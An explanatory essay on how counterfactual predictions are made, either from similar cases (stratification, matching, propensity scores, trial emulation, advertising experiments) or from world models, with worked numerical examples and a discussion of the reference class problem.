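# Counterfactual predictions: learning them from similar cases or deducing them from a model of the world

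## What is a counterfactual prediction, and why can it not simply be checked?

A counterfactual prediction is a claim about the outcome of an action or condition that did not occur. A doctor makes one when she tells a family that surgery would have given the patient two more years. Civil courts depend on them too. The computer scientist Judea Pearl explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that a defendant is to blame for an injury if it would probably not have happened without his actions.

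People also make such predictions before they act. *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals*, by the economists Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), describes someone about to cross a road who expects a car to hit her if she goes now and to miss her if she waits. Once she goes or waits, her belief about the other option becomes a belief about something that never happened.

The word "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, because the "if" part of a counterfactual can be true. Philosophers apply the word to any sentence of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". *Counterfactuals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who says that arsenic would have given Jones exactly the symptoms he has. The doctor may be arguing that Jones did swallow arsenic.

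We can't observe the outcome of an action that nobody took, so people have to make counterfactual predictions indirectly. The two main ways are to look at what happened in many similar cases and to deduce the outcome from a model of how the world works.

### Three questions about one programme

Wellness programmes, with which employers hope to make their staff healthier and cut medical bills, cover more than 50 million workers in the United States. Suppose an employer wants to know whether its programme gets people to exercise. One employee, Ana, joined and went to the gym nine times that year. The employer could ask:

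1. How often do people who join go to the gym?
2. How often would employees go if the employer enrolled them, whatever their own inclination?
3. Ana joined and went nine times. How often would she have gone had she stayed out?

Pearl distinguishes questions of association, intervention and counterfactuals, and pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining. An intervention sets a variable from outside, and he writes it do(X=x) to distinguish it from observing that X has the value x. So P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where X happened to be x, while P(y | do(x)) is its probability when somebody makes X equal x. If a shop has ever charged double its current price, its sales records give P(y | x) for that price, but not P(y | do(x)), because customers may have had reasons to buy in those weeks that they lack now. Pearl reserves the word "counterfactual" for questions about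 imagining. In the broader sense of a claim about an action not taken, a question about an intervention also calls for a counterfactual prediction.

Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019), in *What do Workplace Wellness Programs do?*, measured how far apart the first two answers can be for a wellness programme. They set up a programme at a large employer and randomly chose which of nearly 5,000 employees could join. Gym visits did not differ significantly between employees who could join and those who could not. But people who used the programme went to the gym 7.4 times a year, while people who did not went 3.8 times, according to Advisory Board (2018), a health-care research company. An employer with only those last two figures might conclude that the programme nearly doubles exercise.

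The likely reason is that healthier people signed up. In the year before the programme began, Jones and colleagues found, the future participants already had lower medical spending and healthier habits than their colleagues. Prior health is a confounder in this example, meaning a factor that influences both which action someone takes and what outcome follows. In the earlier working paper of the same title, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2018) also reported no significant first-year effect on medical spending, health behaviour, productivity or self-reported health, and their confidence intervals excluded 83 per cent of previous estimates for medical spending and absenteeism. (Chance decided who could join, and employees still decided whether to. The trial therefore speaks most directly to what an employer achieves by offering a programme, which is a little different from enrolling everyone.)

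The second and third questions are easier to confuse because both contain a "would", but only the third uses what actually happened as evidence about the case. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip. You call heads and lose. If the coin is fair, either call wins $5,000 on average, so the average effect of calling one side rather than the other is zero, which answers the second question. For the third question, you know the coin landed tails because you called heads and lost, so calling tails would have won you $10,000.

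### Two potential outcomes, one observation

Statisticians write A=1 if a person takes the action and A=0 if she does not. Y(1) is the outcome she would have if she took it, and Y(0) the outcome if she did not. These are her potential outcomes, and both are defined whether or not she takes the action. The effect of the action on her is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to observational data in 1974.

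This example uses four invented employees to show what the notation is for. The numbers are each employee's gym visits in a year, and the employer sees only the bold ones.

| Employee | Joined? | Visits if she or he joins, Y(1) | Visits if not, Y(0) | Effect, Y(1) − Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | **9** | 6 | +3 |
| Ben | yes | **6** | 9 | −3 |
| Carla | no | 5 | **3** | +2 |
| Dan | no | 3 | **5** | −2 |

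Those who joined average 7.5 visits and those who did not average 4, a gap of 3.5. The average would be 5.75 whether everyone joined or nobody did, so the programme has no effect on average. For Ana, joining adds three visits. These are correct answers to three different questions, and the employer can calculate only the first from its records.

The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the term "fundamental problem of causal inference" for the fact that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same case, or therefore the effect of the action on that case. At least half of the potential outcomes are always missing, as van Buuren points out in *Problem of causal inference*, and more than half are missing before anyone has acted. We can check an ordinary forecast, such as rain tomorrow, by waiting. We can also check a prediction that Ana will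 make nine gym visits if she joins, provided she joins, but then we can never observe what she would have done otherwise.

Holland stressed the word "observe", and two of his examples show why. A fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic course and takes a test at the end. No one will ever see the score the same child would have had after a year of the standard course. When I flick a light switch and the light comes on, I also see only one of the two outcomes. I feel I have seen both because the room was dark a moment ago, but I am assuming that it would still be dark now had I left the switch alone. That assumption is an excellent one, though I would lose confidence in it if the light had been going on and off by itself all evening.

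Holland described two ways around the problem. An investigator can assume that the object would have responded as it did at an earlier time, or as a second object prepared to match it does. Or she can estimate the average effect over a population, rather than the effect on a single object, by exposing some members to the action and others to the alternative. He wrote that both approaches rest on assumptions that usually can't be tested, though careful work can make them believable. Random assignment makes the assumption behind the second approach very believable, so the wellness trial deserves more trust than the raw gym figures.

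Even a perfect randomised trial could not settle the claim about Ana. Suppose a huge workforce is made up of equal numbers of Anas, Bens, Carlas and Dans, and chance decides who joins the programme. In both groups, a quarter of the people will go three times, a quarter five times, a quarter six and a quarter nine. An employer would see the same result if the programme had never changed anybody's habits. Wang and colleagues make the general point that claims like the one about Ana depend on how the two potential outcomes go together in the same person, which cannot be determined from randomised experimental data. The reason, as Pearl explains more plainly, is that experimenters cannot re-run a drug trial on people who have already had the drug.

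### A hand in the fire, a failed bank and a world without gravity

Counterfactual claims "cannot be empirically validated", as Di Tillio and colleagues put it, yet people argue about them sensibly and find some much more reasonable than others. People even change their opinions about them in light of evidence that arrives after the chance to act has gone. In one of their examples, John studies for an exam instead of going to a party. At that point, nobody knows whether he would have passed if he had gone to the party. When he fails, it becomes more likely that he would also have failed after the party, although no one has observed that outcome.

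How much confidence such a claim deserves varies enormously, and the same economists set out the range with three questions.

If a person had put her hand in a fire for several seconds, it would have burned. Nearly everyone is certain of this, even though in this example she kept her hand out.

People who know a great deal about finance disagree about what would have happened if the US government had saved Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008. The crash of 1929 resembles the crisis of 2008 in some ways but differs in others, and the two are not independent, since the first influenced the course of the second. Economists also understand the world economy less well than people understand fire. One person can point to a rescue after which confidence returned and argue that saving Lehman would have done the same, while another can point to a rescue that failed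 to stop a crisis. Both arguments have some merit, and the answer depends on how much weight each comparison deserves.

What would have happened if gravity had not existed? Perhaps there would have been no atoms, or only light ones. Nobody has tested either conjecture, since every observation comes from a world with gravity, so the fact that neither has been refuted is no evidence for it. Di Tillio and colleagues conclude that the only reasonable answer is that we have no idea. That seems slightly too strong. If we remove the gravitational force from Newton's mechanics, the theory predicts that the planets would leave their orbits in straight lines, which is a definite answer to what would happen if gravity stopped today. But it doesn't answer the harder question of what sort of universe would have formed without gravity.

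In these examples, confidence goes with having similar cases and knowing the mechanisms at work. The fire question has plenty of both, and either would be enough to answer it. The long record of burned hands would do for someone who knew nothing of heat or skin, while someone who knew what heat does to living tissue could answer without having heard of a single burned hand. The gravity question has no similar cases, and nobody has tested any rules in such a world. Because similar cases and knowledge of mechanisms increase together across the three questions, we cannot tell from these examples which matters more. In other situations, we can have one without the other. Doctors can learn from many patients that a drug relieves pain long before anyone knows how it works, and engineers can calculate the path of a spacecraft on a route that nobody has flown.

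### Learning the answer and deducing it

In the first method, learning from similar cases, an agent collects past cases in which somebody took the action, looks at the outcomes, and expects the same in the present case. The agent doesn't need to know why the outcome follows, but the past cases must be similar in whatever respects affect it. Otherwise the method fails, as it does with the gym figures. Employees who joined and employees who stayed out worked for the same employer, but they differed in health and habits before the programme began. David Hume's first definition of a cause, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748, Standard Ebooks text), describes the pattern this method looks for. He defined a cause as an object followed by another, where everything similar to the first is followed by something similar to the second.

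The second method is to deduce the outcome from a world model, a representation of how states and actions produce outcomes. An agent can use it to work out the results of combinations that nobody has tried. *Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines* (Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) quotes the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who described the idea in 1943. He wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. In the paper's own example, ball A strikes ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To find out whether A made the difference, one takes A out of the model, lets the rest run as before, and sees that B would have missed. The reasoner needs the right mechanisms and also has to decide which facts to keep. Someone who says that a match would have lit had she struck it keeps the oxygen in the room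 and the dryness of the match, but drops the fact that the match is unburnt. Philosophers who compare close possible worlds and statisticians who write down structural causal models are both trying to make that choice precise. Hume's statement directly after the first definition fits this method: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed."

Hume introduced that sentence with "Or in other words", but it makes a different claim from the one before. A regular succession is a fact about what did happen, many times over, while the second sentence concerns what would have happened in a single case. The philosopher David Lewis remarked in *Causation* that Hume had "defined causation twice over", and the book chapter *Causation and counterfactuals* gives the same reading. Holland, going through Hume's criteria, complained that they completely lacked the idea of a cause that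 could have been different. That complaint is hard to reconcile with Hume's second sentence, though Hume does move immediately to yet another definition, about how the mind passes from the thought of one object to the thought of the other.

The second sentence also gives no method for finding out what would have happened. Hume thought we could only start from observed cases. He argued that nobody can tell what will follow from an object by inspecting it for the first time, however cleverly, and that a single trial does not justify a general rule. If he was right, deducing predictions from a model depends on learning from cases, because whatever anyone knows about mechanisms began as a record of cases.

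## How can outcomes in similar cases justify a counterfactual prediction?

A prediction from similar cases uses their outcomes to estimate the one that was not observed. For example, if a patient took a drug, her doctor can estimate how she would have done without it by averaging the outcomes of similar patients who did not take it.

Statisticians write E[Y(0) | A=1] for the average outcome that people who took an action would have had if they had not taken it. Nobody can observe this average, so an investigator uses E[Y | A=0], the observed average outcome among people who did not take the action, as an estimate. The estimate is correct if the two averages are equal.

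### A treatment that looks harmful

They are far from equal in this invented example. A clinic has 1,000 patients with the same disease, and its doctors have given half of them a new treatment. The table shows how many recovered.

| Patients | Treated | Untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | +10 points |
| Severe | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | +10 points |
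| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) | −14 points |

Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would think that the treatment does harm. Yet mild patients recovered more often with it, and so did severe patients. The doctors gave it to most of the severe patients and few of the mild ones, and severe patients recover less often whatever anyone does. Severity is therefore a confounder. (A reversal like this one is known as Simpson's paradox.)

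We can remove the influence of severity by applying the recovery rates within each group to the whole clinic, which has 500 mild and 500 severe patients. If everyone received the treatment, we would expect 450 mild and 250 severe patients to recover, or 70 per cent of the total. If nobody received it, we would expect 400 and 200 to recover, or 60 per cent, so the treatment adds 10 percentage points.

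The same arithmetic can estimate how many of the treated patients would have recovered without treatment. Of these 500 patients, 100 were mild cases and 400 were severe. If they had recovered at the same rates as untreated patients of the same severity, 80 of the mild cases and 160 of the severe ones would have recovered, which is 48 per cent of the 500. With treatment, 58 per cent did. The raw gap of −14 points therefore combines a 10-point benefit from the treatment with a 24-point disadvantage that the treated patients had from the start (48 per cent expected to recover without treatment, against 72 per cent in the untreated group).

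Doctors can harm patients if they mistake the raw difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people for the effect of the treatment. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the epidemiology textbook *Causal Inference: What If*, imagine that aspirin halves the risk of dying within five years. Because doctors prescribe it mostly to people with a high risk of heart disease, those who take it still die one and a half times as often as those who don't. Hernán and Robins predict that a physician who stopped giving her patients aspirin because of the second figure would be sued for malpractice.

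### What has to be true

The calculation for the clinic was correct only if treated and untreated patients of the same severity were alike in everything else that affects recovery. More precisely, once we know the severity of a patient's illness, also knowing whether she received the treatment must not help us predict how she would have fared with it or without it. In symbols, Y(a) is independent of A given X, where X is the recorded characteristics and a is either action. This condition of no unmeasured confounding is also called exchangeability, ignorability or unconfoundedness (NHS England, *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology*). It applies to the potential outcomes, not the observed ones, which will differ between the groups if the treatment works.

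The condition could fail without changing any number in the clinic's table. Suppose the treatment does nothing, but having someone at home to look after them raises patients' chances of recovery by 20 percentage points. Mild patients recover 95 per cent of the time with such help and 75 per cent without it, and severe patients 55 and 35 per cent. Suppose too that doctors prefer to treat people who have help, so that at each level of severity three-quarters of the treated patients have it, but only a quarter of the untreated do. Then mild treated patients recover at a rate of 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 75 = 90 per cent, and mild untreated patients at 80 per cent. For severe patients the rates are 50 and 40 per cent. These are the same rates as before, even though the treatment now has no effect.

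The clinic also needs treated and untreated patients at each level of severity, a condition called overlap. If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the records would contain no similar case from which to predict how a severe patient would do without treatment. An investigator could still make a prediction by assuming, for example, that the treatment adds 10 points for severe patients because it does for mild ones. But her prediction would then rest on an assumption about how the treatment works, not on similar cases. Anyone with the records can check for overlap, which is not true of unconfoundedness.

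A third requirement is that the action be well defined. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with a heart transplant for Zeus, who would survive if Asclepios operated and die if Hygieia did, so his outcome with a transplant depends on who operates. Similarly, "the effect of aspirin" is poorly defined until we specify the dose, how and for how long people take it, and what they would do otherwise. Different versions of an action don't matter if they all lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, an average over past cases reflects the mix of versions those people received, and it may predict the next patient's outcome poorly if, for example, specialists treated the earlier patients and a trainee will treat her.

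Finally, one person's outcome must not depend on which actions other people take, a condition known as no interference. A training course might help 100 unemployed people in a large city find work. If the city trained all its unemployed, the graduates would compete for the same jobs, and the first 100 people's results would overstate the benefit. In 1980 the statistician Donald Rubin combined this condition with the requirement that actions be well defined, and called the pair the stable-unit-treatment-value assumption (SUTVA).

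### Comparing like with like

Randomisation is the most reliable way to avoid confounding. Hernán and Robins describe a man who wants to know whether looking up at the sky makes passers-by look up too. Whenever someone approaches, he flips a coin, then looks up if it lands heads and straight ahead if it lands tails. In their made-up results, 55 per cent of pedestrians look up when he does and 1 per cent when he doesn't. The coin flip doesn't depend on who is approaching. If he had instead looked up for men and straight ahead for women, a critic could object that men and women may differ in how readily they look up.

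Assigning treatment by coin toss works because a person's potential outcomes, like her genes, are already there when the coin lands. In the clinic, a coin toss would have put about as many severely ill patients in one group as in the other. It would also have divided up the patients with help at home, even if nobody had asked about it. Hernán and Robins imagine research assistants who misread their instructions and treat the group that should have gone untreated. In a large randomised trial, the recovery rates with and without treatment would be the same as if the assistants had followed the instructions, because it makes no difference which group is treated.

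Random assignment also guarantees overlap, since everyone had a chance of being assigned either action. It doesn't make a vague action precise or stop people from affecting each other, and it doesn't help much if many participants drop out or ignore their assignment.

Investigators who can't randomise try to make the treated and untreated groups comparable using the characteristics they have on record. The calculation for the clinic used stratification, which meant dividing patients into groups with the same severity, comparing treated and untreated patients within each group, and averaging the differences. Stratification works well with one or two characteristics but badly with many, because twenty yes-or-no characteristics already create more than a million groups, most of them empty or containing only treated or only untreated people.

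Matching pairs each treated person with the most similar untreated person, or the few most similar. The clinic has 400 treated severe patients and only 100 untreated ones, so each untreated patient has to be matched to four treated ones. This gives the same comparison as before, 58 with 48 per cent. When there are many characteristics to match on, close matches become rare, and the remaining differences within pairs can bias the answer.

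In 1983, Paul Rosenbaum and Rubin reduced all the characteristics to one number, the propensity score, which is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. In the clinic it is 100/500 = 0.2 for mild patients and 400/500 = 0.8 for severe ones. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that if adjusting for all the characteristics removes confounding, adjusting for the score alone does too. An investigator can then match or stratify people by their scores.

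She can also use the scores as weights, counting each person by one over the probability of the action he or she actually received. A treated mild patient had a 0.2 probability of treatment, so he counts five times, for himself and four untreated mild patients. A treated severe patient counts 1.25 times. The 90 mild and 200 severe patients who recovered with treatment become 90 × 5 + 200 × 1.25 = 700 out of 1,000. The same calculation for the untreated gives 320 × 1.25 + 40 × 5 = 600, so the recovery rates are again 70 and 60 per cent. The problem of overlap recurs when propensity scores are near zero or one, because a treated person with a score of 0.01 counts a hundred times and can sway the whole result.

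Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, report that methodologists now prefer to combine such weights with a statistical model that predicts the outcome from people's characteristics. In large samples, the combination gives the right adjusted difference if either the weights or the outcome model is right, a property called double robustness. The combination doesn't correct for a confounder that is missing from both. If help at home explained the clinic's figures, stratification, matching, weighting and every combination of them would give the same wrong answer of 10 points.

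### What more cases buy

Suppose the clinic now runs a randomised trial with 500 patients in each arm, and 70 per cent recover with treatment and 60 per cent without. The difference is 10 points, but chance had a hand in who landed in which arm. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth for that reason alone. Here it is

√(0.7 × 0.3/500 + 0.6 × 0.4/500) = 0.03,

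or 3 points. About 95 per cent of such trials would give an estimate within 6 points of the true average effect, so the doctors can be fairly sure that the treatment helps on average and that the benefit lies between roughly 4 and 16 points. With 50 patients in each arm the standard error would be 9.5 points, and the same result would hardly be worth acting on. With 5,000 it would be just under 1 point. It halves each time the number of patients quadruples.

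That confidence covers only chance error. The raw comparison in the clinic's records, which gives −14, also has a standard error of about 3 points. With a hundred times as many patients in the same proportions, it would still give −14, but with a standard error of 0.3, and the doctors would be almost certain of a figure that is wrong by 24 points. The adjusted estimate of +10 from the records has a standard error of about 3.3 points, nearly as small as the trial's. Whether it deserves nearly as much trust as the trial depends on factors the formula leaves out, such as help at home.

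This confidence also does not extend to any one patient, just as a perfect trial of the wellness programme could not settle the claim about Ana. Giving the same patient both actions in turn solves this problem only under strong assumptions. According to Hernán and Robins, the first action must leave no after-effects, and neither the effect nor the patient's condition without treatment may change between the two occasions.

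### Job training and the wrong neighbours

We can't check unconfoundedness from the records, but we can sometimes check the method as a whole. If a randomised trial has already measured an average effect, an investigator can replace its control group with comparison cases from elsewhere and see whether her adjusted estimate matches the trial's.

The economist Robert LaLonde did this in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). He used the National Supported Work programme, which trained people with very poor job prospects in small groups for up to a year. The women were receiving welfare payments for families with children, and the men were former addicts, former offenders and people who had not finished high school. Random assignment decided who got the training, which raised yearly earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men.

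LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys. The men in the surveys were very different from the trainees, according to averages reported by Imbens and Xu. In 1975, before the training, the trainees earned about $3,000 on average, while the men earned $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. About one in six trainees was married, compared with 71 and 87 per cent of the men in the surveys.

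An unadjusted comparison with the higher-earning men in the survey suggested that training had cut men's earnings by $15,578. When LaLonde controlled for all the characteristics he had data on, including earlier earnings, the estimate was −$1,228. With a smaller comparison group that excluded men who were working in March 1976 and unemployed men with incomes above the poverty line, he got +$1,466. Other reasonable methods gave other answers, and statistical tests of how well each model fitted the data helped little in choosing among them. Someone without the trial's results could not have known which estimate to believe. LaLonde concluded that such evaluations might contain "large and unknown biases".

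In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They recovered the data for the men from old tapes and took a subset whose 1974 earnings were also known. The trial's estimate for this subset was $1,794. Dehejia and Wahba used propensity scores to find survey men comparable with the trainees, discarded the rest, and came close to that figure. But their subset contained only 62 per cent of the trained men in LaLonde's sample, and the effect in it was twice as large as in his full sample.

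Imbens and Xu reanalyzed the data on the same men using ten methods, including recent machine-learning ones. They first checked overlap, which was very poor. Many trainees had no counterpart in the surveys, and most survey men were unlike any trainee. So they also made a trimmed version of the data by dropping trainees without counterparts and keeping one similar survey man for each remaining trainee. Dropping almost all of the 15,922 survey men reduces precision less than one might expect, because there were only 185 trainees to compare them with.

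Trimming brought the methods' estimates closer together. With the lower-earning survey, they clustered around $1,911, the trial's figure for the trimmed group. With the other survey, they were all negative, while the trial's figure was +$306, though the standard errors were so large that this difference could be chance. When Imbens and Xu used LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, most of the modern estimates were also negative, although the trial had found a gain of $886. They call the combination of data behind the famous success an outlier.

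Agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right, because they all adjust for the same characteristics. Once the groups overlap on those characteristics, the methods should agree even if the groups also differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

A placebo test is more informative. The training took place after 1975, so it can't have changed earnings in 1975. Imbens and Xu removed 1975 earnings and employment from the list of characteristics and used each method to estimate the "effect" of training on 1975 earnings. With the randomised control group, the estimate was close to zero. With the surveys, every method found a large negative effect. The main estimates could still be right, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, which may have been the confounder that mattered. But the result could equally come from something that no survey recorded, such as perseverance,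 in which case the main estimates matched the trial by luck. Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a study of lottery players in Massachusetts, which had six years of earnings from before each win, and it passed its placebo test easily.

Even the successful case succeeded only in estimating the average effect. When Imbens and Xu estimated the effect for men with particular characteristics, the trial data gave values from −$236 to $3,817. The untrimmed survey comparison gave values from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter of the trainees appeared to be worse off. An official who used the survey estimates to decide whom to train would have turned away many people for no good reason.

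### Drug trials rebuilt from insurance records

Medicine offers many more trials to test against. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 earlier reviews, found that the typical observational study of a drug came close to the trials, with a median ratio of 0.92 between their results. But it classed 43.2 per cent of the differences as extreme. The errors largely cancelled out across studies, so a single study can be far off even though the median is close.

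Some of those studies were not designed to answer the same question as the trial. To remove that difference, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues in the RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims, and published the results in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023). For each trial, they listed the eligibility rules, treatments, outcome and follow-up period, then looked for patients in the claims who met these criteria. They used propensity scores to match people starting one drug with people starting the other, balancing more than 100 characteristics, and registered each plan before looking at outcomes. The trials were not typical, because they chose ones for which the claims recorded the important confounders and contained enough patients.

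Adjustment brought the estimate from claims data much closer to the result of LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug. The trial's main result was a hazard ratio of 0.87, meaning that bad outcomes occurred at a 13 per cent lower rate with the drug. The claims data gave a ratio of 0.57 before matching, which would have greatly overstated the drug's benefit, and 0.82 after matching.

Across all the trials, the correlation between the trial results and the claims results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In 66 per cent of the pairs, the estimate from the claims fell inside the trial's 95 per cent confidence interval. Wang and Schneeweiss then divided the trials into 16 whose design they had been able to copy closely and 16 whose design they had not. The correlation was 0.93 in the close copies and 0.53 in the rest, but they made this division after the fact. Leaving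 out one or two unusual pairs also moves the overall correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. The agreement is harder to explain away for two trials that were still running when the team finished its analysis. Nobody could have steered the analysis towards the results of those trials, and both later agreed with the claims.

The failures have different causes. In SAVOR-TIMI, another diabetes trial, the drug made no difference to the outcome compared with a placebo (a hazard ratio of 1.00). No one takes a placebo in ordinary care, so the team compared the drug with an older and much cheaper one. In the insurance claims, the hazard ratio was 0.65 before adjustment and 0.81 after. Wang and Schneeweiss had expected unmeasured confounding, because patients on an expensive new drug are probably wealthier than patients on a cheap one, and insurance claims contain little information about wealth.

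The disagreement over IMPACT, a trial in chronic lung disease, had a different cause. The trial found a benefit (0.85), while the claims data suggested harm (1.13). Patients who joined the trial had to stop the medicines they were already taking, which can make people worse for a while and which patients in ordinary care rarely do. Both results may have been correct for the action each measured, but "starting this drug" was a different action in the trial than in ordinary care, so better adjustment for patients' characteristics would not have resolved the disagreement.

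Heyard and colleagues followed this up in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*. They found that much of the disagreement in 29 of the pairs was associated with such differences in design. These included giving up earlier medicines, using drugs that take a long time to work, and starting treatment in hospital, where insurance claims do not record drugs. Slow-acting drugs matter because people in ordinary care tend to stop taking their medicines sooner than people in trials.

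A wider review supports the pattern but shows weaker agreement on average. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs from 49 studies, including the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs where the emulation closely copied the trial. Agreement tended to be worse when the patients in the records differed from those in the trial at the start or when the records captured the outcome poorly.

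### Five thousand characteristics and a bad answer

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tests whether richer data would solve the remaining problems, using 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. A typical experiment had about 7 million users, and the data included more than 5,000 characteristics for each user, among them age, interests, recent purchases and Facebook's own estimate of how likely the user was to respond to an advertisement.

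Each experiment randomly assigned users to a test group that could see the advertisement or a control group that could not. Comparing the two groups gives the lift, the percentage by which the advertisement raised the number of people who did what the advertiser wanted. Gordon and colleagues then estimated the lift without the control group, as an advertiser who had none would have to. Within the test group, they compared users who had seen the advertisement with users who had not, and adjusted for the differences between them. One method grouped users by propensity score. The other, double machine learning, uses flexible models to predict both who sees the advertisement and what they do, and combines the predictions in a way that limits the effect of errors in either. The table gives the median lift for early steps such as viewing a page, middle steps such as putting a product in the basket,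 and purchases.

| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Grouping by propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better of the two methods overstated the typical effect on purchases almost fivefold. An advertiser who believed its estimates would spend far too much. Each experiment had millions of users, so chance can't be the main explanation for errors this large.

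The explanation lies in how Facebook selects who sees an advertisement. Each time there is a space to fill, it holds an automatic auction, and the result depends on the bids and on estimates of how the user will respond at that moment. The users who see an advertisement are therefore often people who would have bought the product anyway. Platforms usually don't keep the details of each auction, so the researchers had thousands of facts about the users but lacked the information that determined who saw which advertisement. They describe this as more of a "data problem" than a "model problem".

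The drug studies did much better with a little over 100 characteristics. This suggests that the number of recorded characteristics matters less than whether they include the reasons why some people got the action and others didn't. I would not read too much into a comparison between such different fields, especially as Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials that suited their data. Many of the drug studies also compared two medicines for the same illness, which probably helped because patients who start one are likely to resemble patients who start the other.

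The advertising methods came closer to the experimental results for campaigns aimed at new customers than for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, few of whom needed an advertisement to buy. They also came closer when a smaller share of the test group had seen the advertisement, which left more unexposed people to choose good matches from.

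## Which cases count as similar?

Stratification, matching and weighting all require someone to choose the characteristics on which people should be alike. Different choices can lead to very different predictions for the same person.

Suppose Eva, who is 72 and runs every week, is considering a hip replacement. She wants to know whether she would be walking without a stick six weeks later. Her hospital has records of 1,000 patients over 70 who had the operation, and 600 of them were walking without a stick by then. It also has records of 500 regular runners who had the operation, and 450 of them were walking without a stick by then. Eva belongs to both groups, so her chance could be estimated at 60 or 90 per cent. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in 1866, and *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it affects most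 accounts of probability, not only those that define probability as a frequency.

The hospital has operated on only ten runners over 70, the obvious group to look at. Seven of them, or 70 per cent, were walking without a stick, but the standard error is about 14 points, so the true rate for such people could easily be 60 or 90 per cent. The two larger groups don't help much either, because their totals would be possible whether all ten of the older runners had done well or none had.

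Adding more characteristics makes the shortage worse. With twenty yes-or-no characteristics, a million records would give an average of about one patient for each of the 2²⁰ combinations. If the patients were scattered at random, 39 per cent of the combinations would have no patients. A class of one gives a frequency of either 0 or 100 per cent. A class of people exactly like Eva contains only Eva, and because she hasn't had the operation, there is no outcome to count.

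Redefining probability does not help Eva. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief about that patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations should count. Eva's surgeon can call his estimate a belief, but he still has to decide whether to base it on her age or her running.

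### Giving each case a weight

Eva's surgeon doesn't have to treat every past patient as either in the class or out of it. He can count each one according to how similar he or she is to Eva. If yᵢ is the outcome of past case i, and s(i, p) is the similarity of that case to the present case p, the prediction is

ŷ = Σ s(i, p) yᵢ / Σ s(i, p).

He multiplies each past outcome by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. This example has three past patients and two opinions about what makes a patient similar to Eva.

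| Past patient | Days until walking unaided | Weight if age matters more | Weight if fitness matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71, runs | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 73, doesn't run | 60 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 40, runs | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With the first set of weights, the prediction is (20 + 48 + 2)/2 = 35 days. With the second, it is (20 + 12 + 8)/2 = 20 days. Weighting lets the surgeon use all his records instead of a handful, but he still has to find the right weights.

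In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) built a theory of choice on the same idea. Their agent remembers past problems, what it did in each and how well it turned out. It evaluates an act by adding up the utilities that resulted each time it chose that act, each multiplied by how similar that past problem is to the present one.

Their agent scores each act with a sum, whereas the formula for predictions gives an average, and the two can rank acts differently. Suppose someone has eaten at one restaurant five times, with a utility of 2 each time, and at another once, with a utility of 6. If all the occasions are equally similar to tonight, the first restaurant scores 10 and the second scores 6, although the average predicts a better evening at the second. An untried act scores zero, so the agent sticks with an act that has gone well enough, and tries something new once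 disappointments have pushed the scores of the familiar acts below zero. This may describe well how people choose restaurants, but the average is the right way to predict what an evening at the other restaurant would be like.

In the original theory, each act has its own record. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), in an earlier version of *Case-Based Decision Theory*, stressed that the agent evaluates any two acts over completely different sets of cases. The theory can therefore do without probabilities or a list of possible states of the world, but nothing ensures a fair comparison. If the diner went to the second restaurant only on her birthday, its high score may have little to do with the food. Separate records also waste information, because a shop that has charged £5 for an item has surely learned something about charging £5.10. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based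 decision theory*, extended the theory to include similarity between acts.

### Learning what to compare

An agent can also learn from experience which similarities matter. In *Second-Order Induction*, the economists Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) give the example of someone judging the quality of cars. A child may think that two red cars are alike. An adult has seen good and bad cars in every colour, and so compares cars by make. Argenziano and Gilboa use "first-order induction" for predicting from similar cases and "second-order induction" for learning which cases are similar.

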